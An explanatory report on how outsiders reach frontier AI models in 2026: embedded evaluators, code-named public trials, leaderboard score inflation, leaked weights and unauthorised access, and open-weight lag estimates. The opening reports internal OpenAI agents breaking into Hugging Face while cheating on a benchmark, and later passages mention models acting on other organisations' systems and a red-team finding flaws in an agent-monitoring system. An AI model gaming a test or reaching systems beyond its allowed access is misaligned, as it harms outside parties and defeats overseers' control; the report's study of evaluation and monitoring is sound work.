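In the summer of 2026, AI agents running internally at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model.

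Apollo stands to gain from this argument, since it wants to do the embedded work. But METR made a similar point in its GPT-5.6 report, before the attack became public. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release tests cannot show whether a model is learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because testers would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside a company, where they can follow training, question staff and examine how it makes decisions.

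Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet existed for evaluators' access or reporting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties.

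METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is more independent. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

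OpenAI moved more slowly, publishing principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. OpenAI later fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

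On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table sets them beside Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and length | What they can examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, length unknown | Internal tools and systems | No prior approval, limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unknown | Models, alignment and safeguards | Unsettled in September |
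| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Unknown |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models and selected alignment tests | One report, with possible redactions |
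| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.)

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

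Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's terms for staff interviews, under which Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

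Even limited inside access can reveal things that a pre-release test would miss. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside testers can do this kind of work, as well as broader audits of internal models like METR's, without waiting for a launch.

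Whether the public hears about an unreleased model still depends on the tester's contract. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, where the reported grounds for redaction include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but not unreleased models. METR could therefore probably warn the public about a model before launch, a right it did not have under its contract for GPT-5.6.

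## Public trials of models under other names

Members of the public sometimes use an unreleased model without knowing what it is, whereas the evaluators and customers described so far knew whose model they were testing. The developer enters the model on a comparison site, offers it free under a code name, or puts it inside a product that people already use.

### How the trials work

The best-known comparison site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of the votes between them.

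A developer can enter an unreleased model on Arena under a made-up name. Under its current policy (Arena, 2026), the site collects at least 1,000 votes, reports the results privately to the developer, and removes the model. The developer learns how its model compares with public ones when voters don't know who made it. The developer also receives users' conversations, after software has removed personal and sensitive data.

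OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. AI developers use it to see how their models handle real code, long documents and heavy traffic. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), users get free access in return for their content. OpenRouter gets a permanent licence to that content and can pass it to a developer it does not name. The developer may train on it only if the model's listing discloses this. Users promise that they have the right to share what they submit, which is a problem for a programmer pasting in an employer's code.

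Publicity is another motive. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) argues that many programmers abroad have heard of Chinese AI companies but never tried their models, and that a free anonymous model attracts people who would ignore one with a company's name on it.

A developer can test a new model in an existing product by switching some or all users to it before announcing it. This shows the developer how the model performs in people's ordinary work. These users have not chosen to join a trial of that model, and anyone measuring the product's performance may not know which model they measured.

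### Three cases from 2023 to 2025

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot, on 7 February 2023, according to Yuton's answer on the company's support forum. At the time, Microsoft would say only that the chatbot used its own Prometheus model and an unnamed next-generation model (Neowin, 2023). On 14 March, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it, which people had largely assumed already, according to GeekWire. Preview users had therefore had access to an early version of GPT-4, customised for search, for five weeks.

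On 29 April 2024, a model named "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena with no documentation. Willison (2024), in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, found its answers comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) reported a guess that it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, of which only the company was correct. On 8 May, Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, reported that an error message had identified the company by exposing details of OpenAI's platform. By then the site had renamed the model and limited it to randomly chosen comparisons. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, and one of its researchers, William Fedus, said the company had been testing a version of it on the site under the new name.

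OpenRouter announced Quasar Alpha on 3 April 2025. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) described it as the first unreleased model that all OpenRouter users could try, and warned that OpenRouter and the laboratory would log every prompt and answer. Eleven days later, *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified it and a second code-named model as tests of GPT-4.1. OpenRouter shut off the free versions that day. Software still using the code names stopped working because OpenRouter did not redirect requests to the paid model, which could have charged people unexpectedly.

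### Confirmed cases from 2026

The table lists OpenRouter trials of models that the developer or OpenRouter later identified. The first three identifications come from 极客公园 and the last two from a copy of OpenRouter's *Stealth* page. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) names the developer of Ox Alpha.

| Code name | Listed in 2026 | Developer and model | Time until identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | Z.ai (then Zhipu), early GLM-5 | 5 days |
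| Hunter Alpha | March | Xiaomi, early MiMo-V2-Pro | Unknown |
| Elephant Alpha | April | Ant's Inclusion AI, Ling-2.6-flash | Unknown |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 days |
| Union Alpha | 16 September | Unbiased, Pareto | Unknown |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | Unknown |

At least one confirmed case also occurred on a comparison site. In April, a video model called HappyHorse, released without its developer's name, reached the top of a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A few days later, Alibaba said the model was its own.

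Ox Alpha was the largest of these trials. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that it processed about 23 trillion tokens in six days, roughly 2.3 times as many as the next-largest launch on the service. Z.ai said it had handled all that traffic on Chinese AI chips, so the trial tested its servers as well as its model. Z.ai published the weights on the day it confirmed the name. It kept users' prompts but did not train on them. Hunter Alpha's developer reserved the right to use prompts to improve the model, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

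Users often guess wrong about who made these models. Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's, though many thought it came from DeepSeek. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra* reported that users attributed Union Alpha to OpenAI, because it wrote like GPT, or to the makers of GLM, but both guesses were wrong.

Technical comparison worked better for Ox Alpha. SiliconANGLE describes a programmer who ran nine checks on the model and found that six matched GLM-5.3. Those six included all four checks of how many tokens the model split text into, while the best candidate from any other laboratory matched at most two of the four. He cautioned that the results showed shared infrastructure, not that the two models were the same, because a laboratory can run different models on the same software. Other testers suspected Xiaomi, and one reading of the token evidence pointed to OpenAI.

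Crouton Alpha, which OpenRouter added on 3 November, is missing from the table because its listing still named no developer after the model had processed about a trillion tokens. Whether to include GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to decide. IT之家's *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出* (2026) reported on 3 November that users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had found that name in their usage records. On one account, it made up 19.8% of use. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A label in a company's own records is better evidence than a guess from writing style, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it was sending users' requests to the new model.

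### Private variants and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A developer that can test models privately can test several and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happened on Chatbot Arena. They audited 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about two million comparisons. To find private models, they collected about 5,800 random comparisons from January to March 2025, including the models' replies about their identity.

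They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, and one to the start-up Reka. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers consider these figures conservative because they did not cover every leaderboard. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the count is less certain than a company's own record, but Arena did not dispute it in its reply. (The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives 27 variants but attributes them to "one provider".)

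Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses this. They began investigating after one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and luck in the voting makes each test come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. One test is right on average. Now the developer tests two identical copies and keeps the higher score. Both come out low only a quarter of the time, so the expected result is:

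¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205

The developer has gained five points without improving the model. With *N* copies, the expected best score is 1210 − 20 × (½)^*N*, which is above 1209 for five copies.

Real errors can take many values. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among two identical copies is about 6 points too high on average, among 10 copies about 15, and among 27 about 20. The paper's general result is that the expected maximum of several noisy scores exceeds the expected value of any one of them. When the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because the developer is also picking a better model.

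Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two pairs of submissions. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The experiment shows that the choice of variant can change a ranking, but two pairs are too few to estimate the average benefit.

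The paper's simulation shows larger gains, but its figures conflict. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

### Arena's reply and its later policy

Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with real voting. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The spread of scores explains much of this disagreement. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27. A standard deviation of 27 could be realistic for variants that differ in quality, but then part of the 50-point gain would reflect those differences rather than error.

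Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of error. Arena's argument about new votes is stronger. Votes cast after the developer chooses a score are not biased by that choice, so if they make up half the total, they remove roughly half of the excess in the published score.

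The two sides also disagreed about who could run private tests. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew of the option. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit variants if Arena had capacity. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Some of those models were part of the researchers' own experiment.

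Private testing also gives a developer more user conversations to train on. When the researchers trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Its April 2026 policy treats every score from an anonymous test as preliminary after release, however many variants the developer tried, but does not specify how many new votes are needed to remove that label. Developers can still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on variants, perhaps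 three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The new policy therefore reduces the error in published scores, but the public still cannot see how many variants a developer tried first.

The model tested on the site can also differ from the one released. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the version that people could download. Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one tested.

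### How close these trials come to the frontier

A trial proves that some members of the public had access to a model on a given date, but it gives little indication of how long the model had existed. OpenAI's red-teamers, for example, had versions of GPT-4o about eight weeks before gpt2-chatbot appeared.

The public may also see only part of what a model can do. Bing's GPT-4 was an early version adapted to one product, and a developer can limit a trial's speed or the length of its answers. Independent results may be scarce because OpenRouter's terms forbid users from publicising confidential technical information about a trial model's performance. OpenRouter listed Union Alpha as having "frontier-level performance" but published no benchmark scores. AI前线 cites a user group's tests, in which Union Alpha passed 136 of 157, one fewer than a version of Alibaba's Qwen that the group itself ran.

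Most of the confirmed 2026 trials probably revealed little about the most capable unreleased models. Three of the six on OpenRouter were "Flash" models, a label companies usually give to faster and cheaper versions. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 six days before its anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared, so Ox Alpha was a cheaper version of a model the public already had. The Bing case is much more informative because GPT-4 was OpenAI's new flagship. For those five weeks, Bing's preview users could use a frontier model that OpenAI had not yet announced.

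## Cases of leaked weights and unauthorised access

Developers choose to run anonymous trials, but in other cases outsiders have obtained a model, or information about one, that the developer meant to keep from them. A copied file of weights and an early news story about a model have very different consequences, although people tend to call both leaks.

### Four events called leaks

| Event | What outsiders gain | Can the developer undo it? |
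|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | The model itself, to run, alter and pass on | No, although some websites will take copies down |
| Someone uses a restricted service without permission | The model's answers, for as long as the access lasts | Partly; it can cut the user off, but the user keeps the answers |
| A model's existence becomes known early | Time to prepare, but no use of the model | No |
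| Technical knowledge gets out | Help in building similar systems or attacking the developer's | No, although the knowledge goes out of date |

A model can affect outsiders who have no access to it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) report that models under test acted on other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

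### Three leaks of weights, 2022 to 2024

The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an early leak. On 10 August 2022, its developer, Stability AI, announced that approved researchers could have the weights, while other people could use the model only on hosted servers. Solaiman dates the leak to 12 days after the first hosted release. Stability AI published the weights for everyone, as planned, on 22 August, 12 days after its announcement, so the leak probably came no more than a few days before the official release. People soon built many tools on Stable Diffusion, but they could have built almost all of them without the leak.

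The leak of Meta's LLaMA language models mattered more, because Meta had not announced any plan to publish them. Meta introduced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case for non-commercial research. On 3 March, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the files. The source was presumably an approved researcher or someone who knew one.

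Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its way of releasing models. It sent takedown notices, including one against a download tool on GitHub. The files kept circulating over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before the release.

Within a week of the leak, LLaMA had become much easier to run. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. It used quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes:

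7 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 14 billion bytes

At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They put the cost at under $600. Meta approved institutions like Stanford, so this work probably did not depend on the leak. Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, was published only as the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the originals separately. The leak let people without Meta's approval do so. It therefore probably helped hobbyists more than academic researchers.

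Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of the leaked LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, but OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. In July 2023, about four and a half months after the leak put LLaMA into public hands, Meta chose to make the weights of its successor, Llama 2, available for most commercial uses.

In the third case, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face on 28 January 2024 without naming its developer. Three days later, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, wrote on X that an employee of a paying early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had trained it from Llama 2 for a few selected customers, and the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked.

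Mensch did not say when the customer received the model. He did say that the main training finished on the day Mistral released its 7B model, 27 September 2023, so the customer had it for at most about four months before the leak.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, and the company did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Users converted the files to a higher-precision format to fine-tune the model and merge it with others. The conversion could not restore the detail lost in quantisation, so they worked from a slightly degraded copy. They also had no licence from Mistral, which probably discouraged businesses from using the model.

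Before each of the three leaks, the developer had let some outsiders hold the files, and no one needed to break into the developer's own servers.

### No confirmed weight theft in 2025 or 2026

No developer appears to have confirmed that anyone stole or leaked the weights of a restricted language model in 2025 or 2026. The publicly reported incidents involved access to models, company data or technical knowledge.

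According to Delaney and Acharya, someone working for the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's unreleased internal language models in July 2025. Delaney and Acharya do not report that anyone copied the models' weights or that an outsider used the models. They also mention that researchers discovered a security hole in DeepSeek's databases in January 2025.

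In an older case, from 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design their models, but did not take a model. Delaney and Acharya say the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. A competitor could use such information to avoid dead ends in its own research, but it would still need the computing power and data to train a model.

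In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers did not reach source code or model weights. AiSeek is a secondary site that relied on a single source, so this account needs better confirmation.

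### Three incidents at Anthropic in two weeks

Between 26 March and 7 April 2026, Anthropic had one reported incident of each kind in the table except a leak of weights. The first incident revealed that Claude Mythos existed. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 March, reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store with close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting.

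In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos, that the model was expensive to run, and that it scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic also wrote that it planned to give defenders early access. Outsiders learned roughly what Anthropic thought of the model, but they could not test its claims.

Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, and blamed human error. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the material did not involve the company's AI systems or core infrastructure. But by the next day, the drafts had apparently surfaced elsewhere online, in two versions with different names for the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

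The disclosure revealed the model to the public 12 days before the official announcement on 7 April. Anthropic confirmed on 26 March that "early access customers" were already testing it, so the 63 days between the announcement and the public release of Fable 5 understate how far ahead of the public some customers were. Their lead was at least 75 days, and Anthropic did not say when their testing had started.

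On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the leak was a packaging error, not a security breach, and exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright takedown request, but people had already copied the code widely. A forum post, *The Claude Code Source Leak*, reported about a thousand copies on GitHub within roughly a day.

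According to the post, the dangerous part of Claude was its weights, which had not leaked. That seems right, although the leaked code has some value to competitors, who could now study the scaffolding Anthropic had built around its models. The leak gave customers little new capability because they could already use Claude Code, and they still had to send their requests to Anthropic's models unless they adapted the code to work with another company's.

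Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview reportedly began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the restricted preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cited documents and an unnamed source in reporting that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

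One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group also reportedly used information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the hackers took about four terabytes of data and that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Anthropic's safeguards for Mythos therefore depended partly on what its suppliers knew and how well they protected that information.

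Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had accessed its Mythos model through a supplier's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no compromise of its own systems and no breach beyond that supplier. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome or the date the group lost access.

A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use some version of the model. The evidence about what they did with it is weaker. Bloomberg's source said they avoided cybersecurity work, and Tom's Hardware reports that they gave Mythos simple tasks such as making websites, partly to avoid attention. Only Anthropic or its supplier could check this against usage records.

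The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, 14 days after the preview began. A developer can cut off unauthorised users only after noticing them, and a few people doing ordinary work are hard to tell apart from legitimate testers. If the reports are right, the group also had the model about two months before the public got Fable 5. It is unclear whether the group's version had the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic removed for Glasswing partners.

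David Lindner, an information security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that if a random online forum had got into Mythos, China already had too. The incident makes this more plausible, because a government has more resources than a small forum. But Lindner gave no direct evidence, and there is no confirmed case of Chinese access to Mythos Preview.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

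Estimating how often models leak requires a count of leaks and a count of the opportunities for them. The public has neither. A simple relation shows the problem:

known leaks ≈ opportunities × chance that each leads to a leak × chance that the public hears of it

Only leaks that become public can be counted. Suppose three are known. The true total is about six if half of all leaks become public, and about 60 if only one in 20 does.

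Leaks of weights are more likely to become known when the person responsible wants others to have the model. The people behind the LLaMA and Miqu leaks posted the files publicly. A government or competitor that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The developer might not notice it, or might choose not to disclose it. California's SB 53 does not require developers to report thefts that injure nobody, so the state government may not learn of it either.

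The number of opportunities is just as uncertain, because developers seldom publish how many people can use a restricted model. Lindner estimated that thousands probably had access to Mythos Preview through its partners, and thought that unauthorised access was bound to happen. If *n* people each have an independent probability *p* of passing on access, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

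If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and 63% with 1,000. This supports Lindner's view that wider access raises the risk, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. The real probability depends on the checks people pass, how closely the developer watches them, and what they could gain from a leak.

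Opportunities for different kinds of leak cannot be added into one total. An approved researcher with LLaMA's weights could share them by copying a file, whereas a Glasswing partner did not have the weights but could share a login or the model's answers. Even a reliable estimate of how often people openly share models they have downloaded would therefore not apply to theft from the servers of a company that never gives its weights to customers.

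## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail

Some developers publish the weights of capable models, so few people need a leak to get them. These open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at three to ten months, depending on the tests and on what counts as catching up. A restricted preview can protect people only until open-weight models catch up.

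### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on a test, then counting the time between the two releases. The table uses ECI scores from a May 2026 Epoch AI study. Kimi K2.6 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Weights | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
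| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

GPT-5 scored just below Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored above it, so Kimi lagged by 153 days, or about five months, on the day it was released. The capability gap that day was 6.1 points (157.73 − 151.60). It widened to 7.8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

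The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If none came out before the study's data end on 28 May, the lag had reached 191 days by then. The average lag over every day in a period is therefore longer than the average over release days alone.

ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI allows for ties. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores each time, and counts the open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If this rule puts Kimi K2.6 level with Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 models, the first clearly better model might be Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. The lag on Kimi's release day would then be only 74 days, so the choice of rule can halve the estimated lag.

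### Why a lag looks backward

The Kimi example shows that people using open models in April had roughly what customers of closed models had in November. It doesn't show when they would get the equivalent of GPT-5.5 Pro, because a lag is known only once an open model has caught up, and none has yet matched the best closed models.

Suppose a closed model reaches one level in January and an open model matches it in May. Another closed model reaches a higher level in June, and by December no open model has matched it. The only completed lag is four months, although the second has already lasted six. An average of completed lags will underestimate the next one if the latest advance is unusually hard to copy.

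UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open models had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever measured, and it cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

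Predicting the lag by extending a trend line is also unreliable. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the lag on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December, though Doubleword warned in the post against relying on a single benchmark. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and another open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. Those lags correspond to the release dates of Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Fable 5 (9 June), so these are probably the closed models that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo matched.

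An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind and still score well below the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's composite index in June. That matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

### The estimates

Epoch AI published an earlier estimate in October 2025, using data from January 2023 onwards. Its headline figure was a lag of about three months, and its detailed result was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with a gap of 7 ECI points. The lag had varied a lot and disappeared for a time in 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

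For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. It described the lag as slightly larger than before, but this is weak evidence of a change. Four months is well within the earlier study's interval, and that study averaged across score levels, whereas the newer one averaged across days.

Another analysis from 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with at least partly private ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open model doing so. It found a lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The lag had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

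Studies of particular skills mostly give longer lags than Epoch AI's overall average. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

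CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, reached a similar result. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, which implies lags of about six and four months respectively. Its full report still rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 came out after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, so that instruction either did not cover this assessment or had lapsed.

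In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a hacking version of the ECI to the newer GLM-5.3, which scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's own tests had made the model look much closer to the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's classifiers pass many hacking requests to an older model, so its score may not reflect what the underlying model can do.

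Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September report that tested models on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture to measure visual and spatial reasoning. Open models were about seven months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated an overall lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

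In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude that the lag halves with each era of language models. They give each era its own benchmarks and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

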